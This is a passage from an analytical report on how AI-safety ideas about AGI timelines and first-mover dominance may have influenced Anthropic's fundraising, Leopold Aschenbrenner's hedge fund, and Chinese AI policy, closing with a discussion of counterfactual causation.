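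Earlier drafts of the prospectus could show how the argument about closing the loop got into it. SEC procedures require a company to publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026) announced the start of those presentations on 10 November, 15 days later. If the June draft already contains the argument, Anthropic chose it before the SEC's reviewers had commented. If the argument first appears in the October version, the SEC's letters to the company, which the agency normally releases after a review, would show whether a regulator had asked for a fuller account of the strategy.

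## AGI timelines in fundraising pitches and investment funds

Private fundraising is easier to study than Anthropic's public offering, which had too many buyers for anyone to learn why each of them bought. In private fundraising, a few investors commit large sums after hearing a pitch, and some later explain why they invested. A researcher can trace the money back to the investor, then to the pitch, and then to any idea in the pitch that came from the safety community.

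Some investors clearly acted on those ideas. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had backed DeepMind out of concern about AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto entrepreneur who gave heavily to effective altruist causes, supplied most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022. But both men already accepted the community's arguments. It is harder to show that safety ideas persuaded outsiders to invest. The best-documented attempt to persuade them is Leopold Aschenbrenner's.

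### From safety research to "Situational Awareness"

Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues (2026) report in *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* that Aschenbrenner was an early convert to effective altruism. According to a Fortune profile, he co-founded the movement's chapter at Columbia University and worked for Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said that he had only shared a brainstorming document on safety and that the real reason was a memo criticizing the company's security, though OpenAI denied this.

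Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as useful each year. Together, these gains would raise "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size could produce AGI by 2027.

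Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that AGI systems would take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. Cassidy (2026), in *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*, gives the essay's dates as 2027 for human-level AI and 2030 for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring overwhelming military power, so he thought the survival of the free world depended on reaching it before China did. According to Transformer, he wanted the United States to expand its computing and energy capacity at a cost of about a trillion dollars.

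The growth in effective compute can be measured, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an analogy, and the conclusion about national survival also depends on a fast takeoff. The essay's successful predictions so far mostly concern the early steps of its argument. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* profile that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing AI spending on the scale of the US defense budget, trouble for software companies, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. An investor could profit from all of these predictions without accepting the essay's claim about the free world.

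### How insiders and safety researchers judged it

A longtime AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, said the essay clearly expressed what many researchers felt. If they are right, the essay spread existing ideas, and an investor who got them from Aschenbrenner might soon have heard them from someone at a lab anyway.

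Many safety researchers felt betrayed because they thought he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch. One former OpenAI governance researcher said that some people "basically think he sold out". Others agreed with most of his forecasts and were glad he had publicized them. A former effective altruism strategist objected that talk of a "race to AGI" could become self-fulfilling, and that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital".

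The objection about capital is weaker than the one about rhetoric. When a hedge fund buys existing shares from other investors, the company receives no money directly, though a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. The fund's investment in Anthropic contributed capital more directly if Anthropic sold it new shares.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried about the essay's effect in Washington. He feared that people who wanted to accelerate AI whatever the consequences would use it, "even if Leopold doesn't believe that".

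### What persuaded the backers

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the fund's backing at about $225 million. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an account of the fund's latest investor letter, says the fund started in November 2024 with just over $100 million. Both figures could be right if investors paid in stages.

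These investors already knew Aschenbrenner before the essay came out. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. The essay may still have persuaded them to invest, but they were already investing in technology.

Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who also backed the fund, told Fortune that he found the essay "provocative" and liked that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, were insiders. Shulman had spent years forecasting AI and had deep ties to the safety community. Duncan said the fund cemented Aschenbrenner's credibility in January 2025, when it bought as AI shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model.

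The second investor, who runs a leading hedge fund, had asked Aschenbrenner why he was not starting a venture capital fund. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the economy so much that investors could fully exploit it only in the world's most liquid markets. This is the most direct testimony that an AGI forecast helped to raise money. But both investors also praised the fund's skill, and they spoke while it was performing well. By then, Duncan had become an adviser to the fund.

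The fund's early growth also suggests that the pitch mattered. By autumn 2025 it had more than $1.5 billion in assets and had reported a 47% gain for the first half of the year. That gain would have turned $225 million into only about $330 million. Unless borrowing accounts for much of the difference, new investors contributed roughly $1 billion to a manager with almost no track record.

### Assets and returns

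The fund reported a gain of 439% after fees for the first half of 2026. It had borrowed heavily, so when AI shares fell in July, banks demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. It lost 67% that month. The positions meant to protect it also failed. Aschenbrenner had bet against the memory-chip maker Micron to offset his holdings in its rivals SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did.

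Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. The numbers are consistent with each other:

5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89

Investors' results depended heavily on when they joined. *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (胡, 2026) gives the fund's total return from launch to June 2026 as 1,551%. Someone who invested at launch would therefore have had almost six times their money at the end of September, while someone who joined in late June would have lost about two-thirds. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes that these results exclude the October fall in AI shares.

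Estimates of the fund's peak size range from more than $20 billion to the $45 billion reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). The fund began 2026 with just over $4 billion of net assets, which a 439% gain would have raised to about $22 billion. The higher estimates must therefore include new investors' money, borrowed money or both. By November, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, the fund managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

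### What form 13F leaves out

Amateur investors followed the fund through Form 13F, on which large US investment managers list certain holdings every quarter. The form covers US-listed shares and some options. It omits short positions (bets that a price will fall), most shares listed only abroad, cash and private companies. Managers have 45 days after the quarter ends to file the form, so they may have sold some of the listed holdings by the time it is published.

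The fund's 13F holdings had dropped to $1.58 billion by the end of September 2026, but most of its money was then in private companies. In *13F-Filing* that November, Klotter (2026) wrote that the fund had lost 92% of its value that year, apparently mistaking a shrinking list of holdings for an investment loss.

The form was also a poor guide to what Aschenbrenner believed. It left out his shares in Anthropic, then a private company, and the SK Hynix shares he had bought in South Korea, which he considered one of his best investments. It listed about $459 million of Intel call options in early 2025, but that figure was the value of the shares the options covered, and the fund had probably paid far less. The form also left out short positions, so a reader could not tell whether one offset a holding in a chip company.

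### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing to investors. The company wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

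The prediction resembles both Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and an ordinary business argument. In a 1988 paper, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained that a company can benefit from moving first if it learns faster than its rivals, secures scarce resources before them, or wins customers who find it expensive or difficult to switch.

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Anthropic's pitch | Ordinary first-mover advantage |
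|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One project | One or more companies | One or more companies |
| Why the lead lasts | Usually because AI speeds up its own improvement | Not explained in the quoted sentence | Experience, scarce resources, loyal customers |
| What the leader gains | World domination | A position rivals cannot match | Higher profits |

Most importantly, the pitch does not explain how a leading company would stay ahead. If Anthropic expected its models to speed up its own research, the pitch was close to Bostrom's argument. If it expected revenue from one model to pay for a larger one, an airline or a chipmaker could have made much the same case. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic gives self-improving AI as the way to stay ahead, but it could have adopted that reasoning after 2023.

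It is just as hard to tell whether the deck's claim about an uncatchable lead brought in investment. Anthropic announced a $450 million round led by Spark Capital in May 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion. The Amazon deal also made Anthropic a major customer for Amazon's cloud and chips, which was reason enough to invest. ChatGPT had set off a rush into AI companies a few months before the deck became public, and Google had already put about $300 million into Anthropic. An investor's internal memo on the deal could show whether the claim influenced the decision.

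Anthropic's public statements at the time had a different emphasis. In March 2023 it warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deployed untrustworthy AI. The warning and the pitch are consistent if Anthropic thought a careful company should lead, but it presented different parts of that view to investors and to the public.

### Altman's warning about China

In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars. The government did not fund OpenAI on that scale. The company instead raised billions from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft, according to Transformer.

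The official who called the claim "a sales pitch" was better placed than most people to know whether such a project existed, but could only infer Altman's motive. Altman may have believed a false rumor. The exact date of the meeting matters because China published a national AI plan in July 2017. If the meeting took place before then, Altman could not have been exaggerating the published plan and would have needed some other source.

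The OpenAI founders' private messages from that July give him limited support. Musk worried about China, but he feared the Chinese would go after OpenAI's work, which assumes OpenAI was ahead. Altman told officials that OpenAI needed money to keep pace. He had also used the Manhattan Project comparison two years earlier, when he proposed OpenAI to Musk as a rival to Google.

OpenAI later used China to support a much wider set of requests. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on President Trump's AI plan. The company appealed to the rivalry in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. Because OpenAI used the same argument for every proposal, the argument is poor evidence of what the company believes.

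### Belief or salesmanship

A speaker who would lose money by being wrong is more credible than one who is paid either way. Altman risked nothing by warning the intelligence officials, whereas Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in his fund, a spokesperson told Fortune. That stake added little to Aschenbrenner's credibility when he started, because he was in his early twenties and stood to earn far more from managing other people's money than he could lose of his own. It added much more by June 2026, when he had a fortune to protect and kept it at risk.

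Another check is to compare what people say to different audiences. Aschenbrenner has kept his forecast of dramatic progress in 2027 and moved his date for superintelligence up from 2030 in the essay to 2028 in the letter he sent investors on 24 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he predicted that Claude would automate 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027, but admitted that the curve behind this was an assumption rather than a fit to data. He would probably have left that out if he were only trying to sell the fund. The fund was not accepting new money at the time, though Hedgeweek reports that he was considering raising more in 2027.

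His conduct in July is harder to interpret. On 24 July he told investors that falling prices were a rare chance to buy. 胡 cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that he was selling Intel shares the day before. He may have needed cash for his lenders and still expected prices to recover. Dated trading records would help settle the question.

Investments that pay off only if AGI comes soon are the most informative about a fund's timelines, but most of this fund's known bets would also pay off in an ordinary AI boom.

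| Bet | AGI by 2028 | Ordinary AI boom | AI slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-chip and data-center shares | Large gain | Gain | Loss |
| Anthropic shares | Very large gain | Gain | Loss |
| Computing power for 2029 at today's expected price | Very large gain | Little change | Loss |

The letter also predicts that Nvidia will lose its advantage once AI can design chips. This forecast depends much more on advanced AI, but the fund had suspended short selling, so it was not backing the forecast with a short position.

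Bets on the price of computing power come closest to testing whether investors expect short timelines. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner thinks computing power could sell in 2029 for $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, while the market expects $1.66. Suppose someone could pay $1.66 now for a contract worth $26 if Aschenbrenner is right and nothing if he is wrong. The buyer would break even on average if the chance of his being right were only 1.66 ÷ 26, or about 6%. So even a bet that pays only on short timelines doesn't show that the buyer expects them.

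A researcher can learn more about the probability a buyer assigns from the size of the bet. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, the buyer would stake nothing at a probability of 6%, and a quarter of their wealth only at about 30%. To apply this to Aschenbrenner, a researcher would need to know how much of his fund is in contracts of this kind, which Form 13F does not show.

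## Whether Western AGI ideas entered Chinese planning

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, and a US congressional commission proposed an AGI Manhattan Project for much the same reason. Both assumed that China was in the race or soon would be. Many Chinese AI plans are available in English, but the translations differ on whether the plans mention AGI.

### Translating 通用人工智能

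The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "in common use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use the term both for AGI and for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can translate, summarize and write code.

The choice of translation can determine whether a Chinese policy document appears to describe an AGI program. China's 2017 national AI plan contains the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the disputed term, 通用人工智能, as "common AI", while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* uses "general artificial intelligence". Kyle Chan of Brookings, in a newsletter copied on the website Personal Learnings, used "AGI" but argued that the few official texts containing the term seem to mean general-purpose AI. DigiChina's translators also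 mistranslated "mathematical models" as "data models", an error that could be used to identify later papers that rely on their version.

Someone coding these documents should therefore work from the Chinese text and decide from the surrounding words.

| What surrounds the term | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A contrast with specialized AI | General-purpose AI |
| Uses in hospitals, traffic or government offices | General-purpose AI |
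| A separate mention of general-purpose large models (通用大模型) | AGI |
| A comparison with the full range of human abilities | AGI |
| None of these, or conflicting signs | Unclear |

The unclear cases need their own category because they can change the result. In an invented example, 40 documents use the term. It clearly means AGI in 6 of them and general-purpose AI in 14, and its meaning is unclear in the other 20. The share of documents in which it means AGI could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, and the researcher should report both figures.

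Words about danger are also ambiguous. 安全 means both "safety" and "security". 可控, "controllable", often appears in the phrase 自主可控, which refers to China controlling its own technology rather than depending on foreign suppliers. A keyword search for concerns about rogue AI could therefore return passages about imported chips.

### What the plans commit China to

Chinese officials could have taken three ideas from Western writers: that a country should try to build AGI, that the first to build it would gain lasting dominance, and that people might lose control of it. Someone can hold one of these ideas without the others, as when a lab founder wants AGI but doesn't expect it to settle the balance of power, or an official who doubts that AGI is near still fears losing control of AI. The belief in lasting dominance matters most to the hypothesis because it gives a government a reason to race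 even if it would rather not.

| Document | Wording on general AI | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | One phrase in a list of basic theories | Research, and world leadership in AI by 2030 |
| Politburo statement, April 2023 | Officials should attach importance to it | Nothing specific |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | In the title | Shared computing power, data and research support |
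| AI+ initiative, August 2025 | Not named | Wide adoption, with milestones to 2035 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Explore" paths to it | Exploration, with no date attached |

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the 2017 plan on 20 July. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before then. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes the plan as part of a worldwide wave of enthusiasm for AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match made a deep impression on politicians.

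The safety community could have affected Chinese policy through AlphaGo, even if no Chinese official read the community's work. If Yudkowsky's introduction to Peter Thiel helped DeepMind get started, it also helped produce AlphaGo, which impressed Chinese officials.

The planners wrote that the major developed countries were making AI a major strategy for competitiveness and security. The White House had published its AI report nine months earlier, so they very probably knew of it. That report discussed the intelligence explosion and advised that it should have little impact on current policy. The planners' own passage on AI's uncertainties lists jobs, privacy, law and international relations, but not an intelligence explosion. They may have considered the idea and set it aside, or never noticed it.

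The plan does use the language of competition. It calls for a "first-mover advantage" and sets targets for China to match the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead by 2030. It defines success partly by the size of the industry, which was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The advantage it describes is much closer to the first-mover advantage of business writing than to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The plan also calls for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but these are hybrids of people and machines.

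The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, used the disputed term in April 2023. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes the Chinese text, 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险, which tells officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem and attend to preventing risks. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the term had apparently never before appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI.

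Party newspapers usually explain such short statements afterward. A *People's Daily* article a couple of months later distinguished specialized AI from AI that can do many tasks, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. *Economic Daily* defined the term by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds more ambitious. The leaders may not have settled on one meaning. They met five months after the release of ChatGPT, so a reaction to that product is enough to explain the timing, even if safety writing had no influence.

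Within weeks, Beijing's city government had plans to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing center, set up a data partnership with nine initial members, and fund research on large models. It also wanted work on 人类意图对齐, or "intent alignment". That term is good evidence of borrowing from Western alignment research, but OpenAI had used similar language in a widely read 2022 paper on training chatbots, so city officials or their advisers could have adopted it without knowing the arguments about extinction.

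Other governments spent less than their language suggests. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI and held a national competition with more than 300 teams. The industry ministry named general AI as a focus for funding, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but the projects called for data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of about 100,000.

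The AI+ initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration. Transformer reports that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's analysis nonetheless treats it as making AGI a long-term national goal. The Chinese phrases it quotes refer to agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", but none contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, so the AGI goal is the analyst's inference. The analysis also treats the 2017 plan's call for "strong generalization capabilities" as a sign of AGI ambitions, though in machine learning, generalization ordinarily means performing well on data not used in training.

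The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence. After encouraging work on AI agents and robots, it includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The next sentence covers general-purpose large models separately. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the phrase must therefore mean AGI, and that the mundane reading, which was safe in 2017, is now hard to defend.

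China's stated commitment to AGI is still small. In the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the first poster complained that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another contributor relayed the point that five-year plans usually influence the promotion of provincial leaders, so even a brief mention can affect where money goes.

The immediate source of the wording is probably Chinese, and Beijing's municipal measures of 2023 are a better candidate than any Western text. They already called for 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", through robots and brain-inspired systems. The match isn't conclusive, because "explore paths" is stock official language.

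### Routes into China

A Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2015, two years before the national plan, but this does not show that any planner read it.

The best-documented route is through scientists worried about losing control of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents, traces concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2021 an expert committee advising the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". Regulators at the time were much more concerned with politically sensitive content.

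International contact then gave the worried scientists more standing. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That October leading Chinese scientists signed a joint letter in Oxford on AI safety, and in November China joined the Bletchley declaration. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

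In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system, in a passage that also covered pandemics. The extinction statement had also grouped AI with pandemics, but the official explanation was about jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In a follow-up article in *People's Daily*, a provincial official came closer to the scientists' concern by asking for research on "frontier safety technology".

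In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues consider it a case of international ideas spreading into a different political system. But they think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and they found few signs that the association would test Chinese models. They therefore have better evidence that the experts were worried than that the government was.

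Two of the three authors had already published on the subject with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank close to the safety community, which may have made them more inclined to see that community's influence. But by their own chronology, Chinese scientists had voiced these concerns for years before signing anything in 2023, so the concerns may have arisen independently.

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, is a more direct link. Its founder, Brian Tse, was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it was part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Concordia organized safety discussions in China, and one of its leaders, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. These ties are good evidence of contact, but they don't show that any official changed position.

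Company founders brought in the goal of AGI more openly. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu AI, described research on "superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment was the name of Aschenbrenner's old team at OpenAI, and Tang very probably got the word from OpenAI, directly or through the press. The term reflects both the ambition to build superintelligence and the worry about controlling it.

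American strategy writing also reaches Chinese readers. 余华莘's (2026) Sina Finance column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, summarizes Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" alongside work from two Oxford institutes on existential risk and the far future. It repeats the forecast that AI researchers could make ten years of progress in one, and describes the start of a technology competition between states. The column cites its sources, so it certainly borrowed from them. But it appeared in August 2026, after the Five-Year Plan, and no evidence connects its author to the planners.

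### Is China racing to AGI?

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders want AI for economic development. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party sees the technology "in a very instrumental way". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries compete over such technologies, but none expected to dominate the world by adopting electricity a year before the others.

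Planned spending supports this reading. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of AI support over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for chips, robots, new materials and other fields. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $100 billion a year on their Stargate data centers. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a skeptic and gave the skeptic the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that the situation could change quickly.

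Other specialists disagree. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* states that the two countries are racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a key strategic goal of research in both countries. The city of Beijing and national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers.

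CSET does not have a single view, however. Helen Toner, then its strategy director, observed in DigiChina's *Forum* that the official account of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session on AI mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. But by her count it did not mention large language models or AI agents either, and an account that omits the whole branch of technology behind ChatGPT would probably omit AGI whatever its writers believed. The account's title is more informative, since it calls for China to be "strongly oriented toward applications" in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

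Chinese military writing took the word "singularity" from Western futurism but gave it a different meaning. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the national plan, described Chinese officers who expected a "singularity" in war, the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. That prediction requires fast military AI, not AGI. Such writing is good evidence that the army wants AI, but not that it expects superintelligence to decide a war.

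Part of the disagreement comes from treating China as one actor. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises asking who "China" refers to as well as what "AGI" means. The evidence indicates that several labs and a few state-backed institutes have AGI as a goal, and that national planning has included a modest AGI goal since 2026.

The belief in lasting dominance is much harder to find, possibly because many Chinese scientists expect a different path to AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who pioneered Chinese research in the 1980s on robots that learn by acting, believes that general intelligence requires a body in the physical world. Zhu Song-Chun, who runs the Beijing institute, takes a similar view. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) reports Zhu's claim that the contest is also a struggle over who controls the narrative. Robots learn more slowly than software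 that rewrites itself, so someone who thinks intelligence requires a body has little reason to expect the fast takeoff on which Bostrom's decisive advantage depends.

The theory also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian suggests that sincere belief and convenience developed together, as they may have at American labs with plenty of chips.

### More talk of superintelligence

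Since late 2025, Chinese discussion of AI has moved closer to the safety community's. A Chinese standards body published the second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern about loss of control. Around the same time, Alibaba's chief executive publicly called ASI the ultimate goal.

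In September 2026, news coverage became a route for Western AGI ideas into China. Axios reported on the 8th that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of the 10th, a Chinese news site had republished a *Global Times* summary, which Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that China officially rebuffed the American warnings as "fearmongering". Another Straits Times article, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

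Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in a 智能爆发 AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), translates the phrase as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The Sina columnist had used 智能爆炸, literally "intelligence explosion". Comparing both terms with Bostrom's Chinese edition would be an easy test of the source. Even without a match, the sequence of rapid growth, conflicting goals and danger to human survival makes borrowing likely.

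Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It is less clear that the leadership has adopted that language, since some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing down. A few days later President Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's published record of their meeting gives little detail.

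Some Chinese developers now sound more like their American rivals. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That autumn, Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

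### Secrecy and foreign audiences

Much of this evidence comes from statements that foreigners were meant to hear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes Zeng Yi's warning about extinction to the UN Security Council, where China wants a reputation for responsibility. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" could likewise be sincere or meant only to reassure. *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* are better evidence because their main readers are Party members, though their editors know that foreign analysts read them too.

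Private assurances have the same weakness. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

Chinese labs may not describe their work in terms that a search for AGI vocabulary would catch. Qian reports that a state-backed institute in Shanghai built a system that fed its own results back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Its researchers never used the term "recursive self-improvement" and described the work in the language of the government's adoption targets.

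American rhetoric can also change what Chinese speakers are willing to say. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't establish a trend, but it describes how American talk of a race could make China more likely to race.

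The Chinese government could keep an AGI plan secret, as it did with its nuclear weapons program, but the computers would be harder to hide. A crash program on the American model would have to gather advanced chips in a few very large data centers, so the absence of such centers is strong evidence against one. ChinaTalk cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, scattered among smaller clusters, many of them underused. Transformer found no concerted effort to centralize them by the spring of 2026. Looking for large data centers would not reveal a program built around robots, which might need fewer chips in one place. These findings also predate the *Qiushi* article, so researchers would have to check again to learn whether the change in language has changed policy.

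## Why a traced idea may not have been the cause

Suppose researchers proved that the editors of *Qiushi* took the phrase "intelligence explosion" from the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book. They would know where the phrase came from, but not whether any Chinese policy would have been different without it. To find out, they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the idea, which nobody can observe.

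### Measuring influence as a delay

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) quotes David Hume's definition of a cause as something without which the effect "never had existed". Courts also count anything that made the event happen sooner. This broader definition suits AI policy, because a government that does not start an AGI program this year might start one next year for another reason.

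The useful quantity is therefore often a delay:

delay = date on which the government would have acted without the advocacy − date on which it did act

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) measures the harm from a hazard by how much earlier it makes people die. If one identical twin is exposed to the hazard and dies from it, and the other is never exposed and dies later, the years between their deaths are the years lost. Ordinary risk statistics, which count how many people fall ill, can miss such shifts in time, and so could a count of governments with AGI programs. If advocacy brought every program forward by two years, a count made after all of them had started would show no effect.

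In this example, a government starts an AGI program on 1 March 2027, after a campaign by safety advocates. The dates and probabilities are illustrative.

| What happens without the campaign | Program starts | Delay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's new model prompts the same program | 1 May 2027 | 2 months | 40% |
| Officials propose it in the next budget | 1 March 2028 | 12 months | 40% |
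| Nothing else prompts it for years | 1 March 2032 | 60 months | 20% |

The average delay is 17.6 months, and 12 of those months come from the least likely row, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess about whether anyone else would have proposed the program.

"Without the advocacy" also needs an exact definition. Höfler points out that the measured effect of a drug depends on whether it is compared with a placebo or an older drug. If Aschenbrenner's essay were the only thing missing, officials might have heard the same forecasts from lab employees within months. If the whole safety community had been missing since 2000, DeepMind and OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and the models that alarmed officials might also have come later. Officials could then have heard the forecasts years later, but much of that delay would reflect the community's part in building AI rather than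 its persuasion of governments.

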